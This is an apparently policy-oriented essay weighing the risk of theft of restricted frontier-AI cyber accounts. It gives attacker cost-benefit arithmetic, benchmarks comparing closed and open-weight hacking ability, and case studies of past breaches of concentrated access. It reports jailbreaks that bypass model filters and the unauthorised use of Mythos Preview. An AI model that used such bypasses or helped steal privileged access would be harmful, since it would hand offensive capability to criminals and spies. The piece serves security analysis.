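*worth of a stolen account = (value per hour of work that public models will not do × hours until the provider withdraws access) − cost of the theft*

The first term excludes anything a thief could do with an ordinary subscription, such as writing a holiday rota, because using a stolen account for it gains the thief almost nothing.

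The dollar values here are illustrative. Suppose the extra work is worth $500 an hour and the provider takes 72 hours to notice the theft and close the account. Each attempted theft costs $2,000 and one in five succeeds, so a successful theft costs $10,000 on average. Suppose also that free models catch up steadily and close the gap after six months.

| Months since the restricted model came out | Value of the extra work per hour | Value over 72 hours | Worth after the cost of the theft |
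|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $36,000 | $26,000 |
| 2 | $333 | $24,000 | $14,000 |
| 4 | $167 | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| 5 | $83 | $6,000 | −$4,000 |
| 6 | $0 | $0 | −$10,000 |

The account stops being worth stealing before the gap closes and the value of the extra work reaches zero. Soon after the fourth month, the extra work is worth less than $139 an hour, which is too little to cover the $10,000 cost of the theft. A provider could make accounts not worth stealing from the first day by closing stolen ones within 20 hours, since 20 hours of extra work at $500 an hour only just covers that cost.

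The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published costs that put the hourly figure in context. In one of its tests, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps to break into a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a full-length run cost roughly $85 with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. If an attacker would otherwise pay a human $100 an hour, again an illustrative rate, a model that finished the job would replace $2,000 of labour. A thief running several such jobs at once could reach $500 an hour fairly easily.

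The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight Chinese model. So nobody would steal an account to save on computing. A stolen account would be valuable only for work that the cheap models fail at or the public ones refuse.

The formula works reasonably well for ordinary criminals but less well for some other attackers. A spy agency that wants one ministry's files may not care about the hourly rate, and a single good exploit might be worth more than everything else the account produces.

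### How far the restricted models lead

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its skill at hacking, and later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everybody. AISI tested both on short hacking problems. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level ones and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a simulated attack on a company network. The gap between the restricted model and publicly available ones appeared to have lasted about two weeks.

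Later tests changed that assessment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some of the first comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic's Glasswing partners had a much stronger one. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that this version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished Cooling Tower before.

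Several of the early tests were also too easy to separate the best models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, including some harder new ones, into one index. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The central estimate of Mythos Preview's lead over the best public model is roughly four months, but the intervals are wide and the lead could have been much smaller.

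These scores measure a model's skill, usually with its filters removed. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), switched off the safeguards on US models for their joint tests. A public model's score therefore shows what someone could get from it after defeating the filters. The gap is much wider for an ordinary user who asks for an exploit and is refused.

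The size of the gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, and found a clear lead for Mythos Preview only in building exploits. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but the organisations may have found more mainly because they searched more, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a very widely used and heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had already run other AI scanners on it. An attacker who wants working exploits therefore has a better reason to steal a privileged account than one who only wants a list of flaws and probably doesn't need the account to get it.

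Besides switching to a rival model, an attacker may be able to add software to a weaker one. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on finding flaws and carrying out whole attacks. Mythos scored 80, ahead of Grok-4.5 at 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 46, according to CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026), an article on a Chinese trade site. Claude Sonnet scored only 13 on its own but performed about as well as Mythos once the testers added an attack harness, which is software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps a long operation on course. If that result holds up, a criminal with $10,000 might do better to spend it on a good harness. The scores may be out of date, because the current edition of Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) has an addendum that replaces some of the original rankings.

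### How long the gap lasts

How long the gap lasts depends most on open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw published weights. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. CAISI separately judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

The next model was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai thought so capable at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic staff then compared it with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 too could build complete exploits on its own. Barry placed it on Epoch AI's cyber index and found a lag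 of six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Open-weight model | Closed model or date it matched | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Various | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, on short tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, on short tasks | 4 months | AISI |
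| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5, on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Mythos Preview, in being able to build complete exploits | About 5 months | Fasano and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The last two rows don't quite agree, because six or seven months before August is earlier than Mythos Preview. The likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but succeeds less often. Z.ai's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, on ExploitBench (54.4% against 78.0%), which tests building exploits for the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. GLM-5.3 came out slightly ahead on CyberGym, at 84.5% against 83.8%,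 but Epoch AI suspects that the best models have more or less reached that benchmark's ceiling, so the near-tie means little.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing a free competitor as dangerous. But the comparison hurts Anthropic's own position, because it means restricting Mythos Preview kept this ability scarce for only about five months.

A lag of a few months can hide a large difference in what models can do. In July, the government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but never reached the top rung, where an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The best American models reached it on about 20 of the 41 problems. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average,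 compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack once in ten attempts, which may be enough for a criminal who can try ten badly defended companies.

In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular similarly concluded that open-weight models have the basic knowledge but are less reliable over long operations. A rough calculation is consistent with this. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks leading models could finish 80% of the time, measured in human expert time, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can manage tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than the trend, so their lead was probably larger.

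The catch-up might also slow down. AISI warned that its July figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made, but GLM-5.3 repeated at least part of it within weeks.

### Getting past the filters instead

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, it said it had trained the first version mainly to be more permissive than the public GPT-5.5, not much more capable. OpenAI didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. Someone who stole a GPT-5.5-Cyber account in May would therefore have gained little beyond a more permissive model. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that OpenAI made the model more capable in June.

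A jailbreak of the public model gives the same permission as a stolen account, which limits what the account is worth to an attacker. In the earlier illustration, the account cost $10,000 to steal and left the thief $26,000 ahead. If a jailbreak that unlocks the same work cost $15,000 to develop and also lasted 72 hours, it would leave the attacker $21,000 ahead, so stealing the account would be worth only $5,000 more. If the jailbreak cost $10,000 or less, the attacker would have no reason to steal the account.

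Better filters on public models make privileged accounts more valuable to thieves. Escrow has the same problem, since a stored key is worth more when the cipher is too strong to break. A provider that improves its public filters should therefore expect more attacks on its trusted customers.

Anthropic's filters seem to be strong enough for this to matter. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the public Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. A narrow jailbreak apparently prompted the government's order, but by Anthropic's account it revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic was arguing against the order, so it had a reason to play the jailbreak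 down. It also admitted that someone will probably find a universal one eventually. If that happens, then until Anthropic blocks it, a stolen Mythos account will give an attacker little beyond saving the effort of jailbreaking Fable 5.

Open-weight models need little or no jailbreaking. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against the Claude models they tried. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An attacker who can wait half a year will therefore get most of what a privileged account offers today, free and unmonitored.

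However, by the time a patient attacker has a free model as good as Mythos Preview, defenders using Mythos Preview will have repaired some of the best targets. A stolen account is therefore most valuable in the first weeks after a release, and probably more valuable then than the steady decline in the table suggests.

New releases can also reopen the gap. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after Mythos Preview. If a new model restored the full $500 an hour every two months, the stolen account in the table would never be worth less than $14,000. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at cyber tasks, so the real effect was probably smaller. The lag of four to seven months limits how long any one ability stays scarce, but the accounts keep their value as long as the restricted models keep improving. Resale prices would measure that value more directly than any benchmark.

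## Breaches of other systems that concentrated access

Premise 3 was that attackers respond to the price of stolen access and that some of them succeed. Privileged AI accounts have existed for less than a year, but phone companies, security firms and governments have kept comparable powers in a few hands for decades, and outsiders have repeatedly gained access to them. Of the seven cases considered here, the one that most resembles a privileged AI tier is a programme through which Microsoft tells security companies about software flaws before they are made public.

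### Wiretap systems

Phone companies in many countries must be able to copy a customer's calls to the police when a court orders it. This function is built into the network's switches, the computers that connect calls, and can copy any customer's calls.

In August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, intruders took over this function at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile network. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, reconstructs the breach largely from testimony to the Greek parliament. The intruders hid software on three switches, and later on a fourth. The software sent copies of about 100 people's calls to prepaid phones. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, three senior ministers, the mayor of Athens and peace activists.

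Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's wiretap package, but a software upgrade to its Ericsson switches in early 2003 included the basic wiretapping function. Ericsson sold a separate management program in which staff would enter each court order, so that an auditor could compare the authorised taps with those actually running. Vodafone didn't have that program, so its network had this dangerous capability without the main control on it.

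The intruders went undiscovered for about seven months. In January 2005 an update to their software stopped some text messages from arriving, and Ericsson found the software while looking for the fault. Vodafone removed it at once, which warned the intruders, and later lost the access logs and visitor books that might have identified them. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought an insider's help would have made the job much easier but found no conclusive evidence that the intruders had any. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former employee of the US embassy.

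According to Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, who later helped write the 2015 paper against escrow, both took the Greek wiretapping affair as evidence that built-in wiretap functions attract abuse. Bellovin's *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) puts a lesson about logging first, however, and that order seems right. The built-in function saved the intruders from writing their own, but they wanted particular people's calls, and the switches were a good place to get them anyway because calls cross the core of the network unencrypted.

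The American case was much larger. In late 2024 US officials confirmed that Chinese state hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American phone companies, and by the end of December the White House had counted nine such companies. The hackers took large numbers of call records, reportedly from more than a million people, and the calls or messages of a much smaller number, mostly in government and politics. They also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. A spy agency can use this to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching. Years earlier, Chinese hackers had broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, an incident that Abelson and colleagues cited in 2015.

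From what officials have described, the hackers reached the wiretap systems after breaking in by other means. They mostly used stolen passwords and known router flaws that the companies hadn't fixed. The White House said one administrator's account at one company controlled more than 100,000 routers. That account is a better example of concentrated access than the wiretap system, even though nobody had intended to concentrate access there.

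In August 2025 the FBI said the hackers had hit at least 200 American organisations and had been active in 80 countries. US and allied agencies dated the activity back to at least 2021. Cisco, which makes many of the routers, found that the hackers had stayed inside one network for more than three years.

### Login secrets and certificates

In March 2011 the security company RSA announced that intruders had stolen data about SecurID, a small device that shows its owner a new login code every minute or so. The device computes each code from a secret number called a seed, and the customer's server uses the same seed to compute the same code. RSA kept copies of its customers' seeds, much as an escrow agent would.

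The intruders got into RSA's network through a phishing email, according to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* (2011). RSA noticed them while they were still there but was slow to tell customers what they had taken. Bellovin's *RSA Breach Fallout* (2011) criticised this silence because it meant customers could not judge how to protect themselves. In June RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen data in an attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011).

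Tens of millions of people used these tokens, so the theft could have weakened logins at thousands of organisations. But the only confirmed use of the stolen data was the attack on Lockheed, which Lockheed said it had stopped, though SC Magazine's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach* reports that some experts doubted this. Threatpost (2011) reported that RSA had suspected from the start that the thieves were targeting defence contractors. Most of the known damage was the cost of replacing tokens, including 45,000 at Lockheed alone, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*.

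DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, did much worse. An intruder got into its network in June 2011 and in July began issuing certificates in other organisations' names, at least 531 in all, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed on July 19 and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but did not disclose the breach. At the end of August, a user in Iran asked on a Google forum why Chrome was warning him about Gmail. The warning appeared because Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it.

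Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach, found that browsers at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate. Whoever controlled the connection could have read those people's email. Fox-IT also found that a single weak password gave access to all the servers that issued certificates. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, and it was bankrupt within a month.

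The best-documented case involves a stolen Microsoft signing key. Cloud companies use such keys to sign tokens, digital passes that show a user has already logged in. In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the stolen key to sign its own tokens. Because of a separate flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, the group could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. It read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department.

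These figures come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The company had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced such keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that still worked.

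The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Few if any of the other victims had those logs. By March 2024 Microsoft had drawn up 46 theories of how the group obtained the key and had confirmed none. The group may have found it in Microsoft's corporate network, which it entered in 2021 using the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought in 2020. It had apparently compromised the laptop before the sale. If the group found the key in 2021, it had the key for about two years before anyone noticed.

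The board's review also contains the best evidence that attackers seek out concentrated secrets. Google linked Storm-0558 to the 2009 break-ins at Google and dozens of other companies, and to the RSA theft. The 2009 attackers searched for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept their keys. If Google is right, the same people pursued the same kind of secret for fourteen years.

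When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, the group almost immediately began sending phishing messages to the same victims. These people would have faced attacks even without the key, but the key made the attacks harder to notice and let them reach more accounts. Other cloud companies had already limited that reach by the time of the theft. Amazon's cloud service gives each customer separate keys, and Google records the passes it issues wherever it can, so it can recognise forged ones.

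### The NSA's attack tools

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the US National Security Agency. The most damaging, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows and came out in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May the WannaCry ransomware, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. England's health service had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. NotPetya followed in June. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine, but it spread around the world, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

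Nobody has publicly established how the tools got out. A contractor who had taken home a huge number of secret files went to prison, but prosecutors never accused him of giving anything to the Shadow Brokers. Files in the first release dated from 2013, so the thieves may have had them for three years before the release. The security company Symantec later found that a Chinese group was using versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, before the leak. The group may have captured them during an NSA attack.

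The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue for years without causing anything like WannaCry. It wanted to go unnoticed, and an attack that spread widely would have drawn attention. Once other people had copies, the NSA couldn't take the tool back or control whom they attacked with it. The same would be true of an exploit written with a stolen AI account.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security companies

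Microsoft releases most of its security fixes on one Tuesday each month, and attackers start working on the flaws as soon as the fixes are out. Makers of antivirus software and firewalls need time to update their products to detect these attacks, so in 2008 Microsoft began giving some security companies details of the flaws in advance through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). According to The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025), the programme had around 100 members. Most got the details 24 hours early, and a smaller group could get them up to two weeks early. Members sometimes also received proof-of-concept code, a short program that demonstrates a flaw and gives an attacker a good start on exploiting it.

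Microsoft's reasoning is similar to that behind the AI companies' trusted tiers. Microsoft vets companies, binds them by contract and gives them dangerous knowledge before attackers have it. However, it excludes companies that make penetration-testing tools, while Anthropic's Red Team Access requires applicants to prove that they do offensive work.

#### The leak of 2012

On March 13, 2012, Microsoft fixed a serious flaw in the Windows feature that lets people control a computer remotely. Code that exploited the flaw was public two days later. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised a data packet in the code as his own unpublished work and concluded that it had leaked after Microsoft shared it with its partners (Redmondmag's *Windows RDP Exploit Code Possibly Leaked by Microsoft Partner* (2012)). Writing for Microsoft, Yunsun Wee agreed in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*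 (2012) that the code appeared to match what members of MAPP, the company's partner program, had received. In May, Wee announced in *MAPP Update* (2012) that Microsoft had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

The harm was probably small, because the fix was already out and the public code could crash a computer but not take control of it. However, Microsoft learned of the leak because one man happened to recognise his own data. If the leaker had rewritten the code or used it in secret, Microsoft might never have known.

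Wee wrote that Microsoft had strengthened its controls. Nine years later the company suspected at least two more Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in Exchange, its email server software, before a worldwide hacking campaign. It never publicly confirmed this.

#### SharePoint in 2025

In July 2025 hackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The victims included the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the weakness at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, and Microsoft planned to release a fix on July 8. It notified MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. The first attacks Microsoft could find were also on July 7. On July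 25 Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that the company was investigating a possible leak.

Experts told The Wire China they were suspicious of the timing and of three Chinese groups using the same flaw at once. But ProPublica reported that Microsoft had engineers in China supporting SharePoint, so the details could have leaked from the company itself. A skilled group might also have found the flaw on its own.

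A leak from MAPP also couldn't easily account for all 400 victims. Microsoft's first fix was incomplete, and hackers found a way around it. Bloomberg's article placed the widespread attacks in the days before July 25, more than a week after that fix. Details leaked early might have helped the hackers get around the fix, but the leak itself would explain only why the first attacks came a day before it. Microsoft has not said what its investigation found. In August a spokesman mentioned "multiple working theories on the cause", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025).

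Whatever happened in July, the programme had a weakness, because its Chinese members had to report software flaws they discovered to their government. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovery. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security firm SentinelOne, found that China's foreign intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, can see those reports. The Wire China counted 19 Chinese members, 12 of which had also agreed to supply flaws to a database run by the Ministry of State Security. Ten of the 12 held the top rank, which required submitting at least 20 flaws a year, three of them critical.

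A non-disclosure agreement gives little protection if a member's government can demand the same information. Checking the company's honesty wouldn't have helped, because an honest company obeys the law where it operates.

Some specialists still saw reasons to keep Chinese members. Microsoft has customers in China who need protection, and Adam Kozy of the consultancy SinaCyber thought the arrangement helped the United States understand what China could do. But he saw little sign that anyone had checked which members were behaving responsibly.

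In July 2025, Microsoft changed the rules so that members in countries with compulsory reporting would no longer get proof-of-concept code, only a general description when the fix was released, Claims Journal reported. Microsoft's current rules are slightly looser and give these members general information six hours before the release. Other members get 24 hours' notice, or five days once they have a good record. Thirty days after each release, every member must report which flaws it built protections for. These rules are sensible, but Microsoft did not restrict Chinese members until 13 years after it expelled the first of them for leaking.

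### What the cases have in common

| Case | What was concentrated | Who got in | Time before discovery | Known harm | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vodafone Greece (2004–05) | Power to tap any customer | Unknown | About 7 months | About 100 people's phones | Auditing of taps |
| RSA (2011) | Seeds for tens of millions of tokens | A group that Google links to Storm-0558 | Noticed during the break-in | One confirmed attack, which the target says it stopped; replacement of tokens | Defences against phishing |
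| DigiNotar (2011) | Power to certify any website | Unknown | A month inside the company, over two in public | Users at about 300,000 internet addresses | Passwords and separation of servers |
| Storm-0558 (2023) | Key to almost any Exchange Online mailbox | Chinese espionage group | A month of use, perhaps two years after the theft | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Replacement of old keys; checks on passes |
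| Salt Typhoon (2024) | Wiretap systems and control of routers | Chinese state hackers | Over 3 years in one network | At least 200 US organisations; call records of perhaps a million people | Router updates; limits on administrators |
| Shadow Brokers (2016–17) | NSA attack tools | Unknown | Perhaps 3 years | Over 200,000 computers (WannaCry); about $10 billion (NotPetya) | Unknown at the NSA; slow updates elsewhere |
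| MAPP (2012, 2025) | Early details of Microsoft's flaws | A member in 2012; unknown in 2025, if there was a leak | 2 days after the fix in 2012 | Probably little in 2012; some share of 400 victims in 2025, if there was a leak | Confidentiality agreements |

Only the 2012 MAPP leak certainly came from a trusted party, though security writers often warn about suppliers and insiders. It is reasonable to suspect insiders at Vodafone and the NSA, and one theory is that Microsoft's key was stolen through the laptop from the newly bought company. At RSA, DigiNotar and the American phone companies, outsiders got in by ordinary means. The pattern is much clearer among the victims. The State Department, Lockheed Martin and the Iranian Gmail users were all harmed by a weakness at another company, and the Iranians had probably never heard of DigiNotar. This kind of harm fits the definition of systemic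 risk.

These breaches were usually discovered late, and often by an outsider or by accident. Late discovery makes a stolen account more valuable. The earlier illustration assumed that a provider would close the account within 72 hours, which gave the thief a profit of $26,000 when the model was new. Storm-0558 used Microsoft's key for about 40 days. At the same $500 an hour, that much access would be worth $480,000, or $470,000 after the cost of the theft. AI providers may well discover a theft sooner than Microsoft did, since the requests run on their own machines, but 72 hours would be fast compared with these cases.

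The number of victims depended more on who had the access than on how far it could reach. Storm-0558 could have opened nearly any Exchange Online mailbox but chose a few hundred accounts. Microsoft thinks the group held back partly to avoid detection. The intruders at Vodafone tapped about 100 people on a network with millions of customers. The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya showed no such restraint. A spy with a stolen AI account might therefore do narrow harm for a long time, until someone less careful gets hold of the exploits.

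### From cases to rates

All seven cases are on the list because something went wrong, so they can't show how often concentrated systems fail. Let *N* be the number of comparable systems multiplied by the years each has operated, *b* the chance that attackers breach a given system in a given year, and *d* the chance that a breach becomes public. The expected number of publicly known breaches, *k*, is then

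*k = N × b × d*, so *b = k ÷ (N × d)*.

Suppose there have been seven known breaches among 70 systems that each ran for ten years, so *N* is 700 system-years. If every breach becomes public, the yearly chance of a breach is 1% per system. If only one in four does, it is 4%. If there were 700 such systems instead of 70, the chances would be 0.1% and 0.4%. The highest of these estimates is forty times the lowest. We can't tell from the seven cases which is right, because nobody has counted the systems that were never breached or the thefts that went unnoticed.

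Prevelakis and Spinellis described major break-ins to networks as "exceedingly uncommon". Yet the one they wrote about came to light only because the intruders botched an update, so a break-in by more careful intruders would have gone unreported. Public knowledge of breaches also depends on official inquiries. The Cyber Safety Review Board had begun to investigate Salt Typhoon when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, so Salt Typhoon has no equivalent of the board's detailed account of the Microsoft key.

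Some very valuable secrets have no known thefts. They include the key at the root of the internet's naming system, which volunteers from several countries help to guard, and the key Apple uses to sign iPhone updates. Defenders of concentrated access can fairly cite these examples, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Even with a 17% yearly chance of theft, a system would have about a 5% chance of going 16 years without one, which is roughly the time since the naming system got its first root key in 2010. Some of these secrets may also have been stolen without anyone noticing. In April 2023, there was no known theft of Microsoft's signing key, although Storm-0558 may have had it since 2021.

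MAPP is the only one of the seven with numbers that allow even a rough estimate of how often members leak. It had run for about 17 years by 2025. If it had 100 members throughout, which is probably too many for the early years, that makes 1,700 member-years. Microsoft confirmed one leak in that time, and there were three if its suspicions in 2021 and 2025 were both right. That puts the chance of a given member leaking in a given year between 0.06% and 0.18%. At those rates, a programme with 200 members, about the size of Project Glasswing in the summer of 2026, would have a leak every three to nine years on average. The true rate is probably higher, because a leak would go uncounted if a member passed details on quietly or lost them to a hacker without noticing.

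Even a reliable breach rate for concentrated systems wouldn't by itself show that concentration attracts attackers, because they break into ordinary companies every day too. The escrow argument needs a comparison between the two rates. Storm-0558's long pursuit of login keys is better evidence, but it concerns only one government-backed group.

That limits what we can learn about premise 3 from these cases. They leave little doubt that state spies seek out concentrated access and sometimes get it. None clearly began with a criminal seeking money, although one of the three groups in the SharePoint attacks later deployed ransomware. The earlier dollars-per-hour calculation was about thieves of that kind, and these seven cases provide almost no evidence of how such thieves respond to price.

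## Breaches of restricted AI access so far

Criminals steal AI access for money, so the AI cases offer some of the evidence about profit-seeking thieves that the older breaches lacked, though nearly all of it concerns ordinary accounts. Two reports from 2026 describe outsiders getting into Anthropic's restricted models before release. The April report is well supported, but the June one is close to a rumour.

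### Mythos Preview in April 2026

A handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which broke the story two weeks later. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The group also gave Bloomberg's reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that the access was real.

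The forum was a Discord channel for people who collect information about unreleased AI models, as The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) explains. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group found the model by combining that member's credentials with details leaked from the AI training startup Mercor.

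The group reportedly used Mythos Preview regularly, but not for cybersecurity, and said it was motivated by curiosity. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. If so, fear of monitoring may have prevented some harm. But monitoring for dangerous requests may miss an intruder who makes only harmless ones, and this group apparently went unnoticed for two weeks.

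Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's systems. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the intrusion from journalists, though the company didn't say so. The group still had access when Bloomberg reported on it, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

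Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but this is unconfirmed. Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that it wasn't clear which vendor was involved or how extensive the access was. The reports from that week also don't establish whether the vendor's copy of the model had any filters, or whether anyone in the group shared the access with others.

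At the illustrative $500 an hour used earlier, two weeks (336 hours) of access would have been worth $168,000 to a criminal. This theft probably cost far less than the $10,000 assumed in that example. The forum members made no known attempt to earn money from the access.

That complicates the comparison with escrow. Restriction attracted these people, but they seem to have wanted the model because it was unreleased, and they might have pursued a harmless unreleased model just as eagerly. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing in effect challenged outsiders to get in. Such publicity attracts hobbyists as well as spies and thieves, and hobbyists don't weigh the cost of an attack against what they could sell the model for.

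David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. If each of 3,000 people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did, though the number of people and the individual risk are both guesses. But the group got in through a contractor that tested models for Anthropic, and anyone counting only the companies chosen to receive Mythos Preview could easily miss that contractor.

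Lindner also concluded that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. That doesn't follow from the April case, although a later report also suggested Chinese access. In June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The suspicion was reportedly part of the reason for the US order that month restricting Anthropic's models. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their talks about the order, and the White House adviser David Sacks publicly said the reason for it was a jailbreak. One anonymous source isn't enough to count this as a breach.

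### The alleged resale in June

On June 3, the name of an unannounced model, claude-oceanus-v1-p, appeared in Anthropic's developer console. TestingCatalog (2026), a site that tracks unreleased AI products, reported that outside testers got access around the same time and described Oceanus as the next step after Mythos Preview. It may have been an early version of Mythos 5, which came out soon after.

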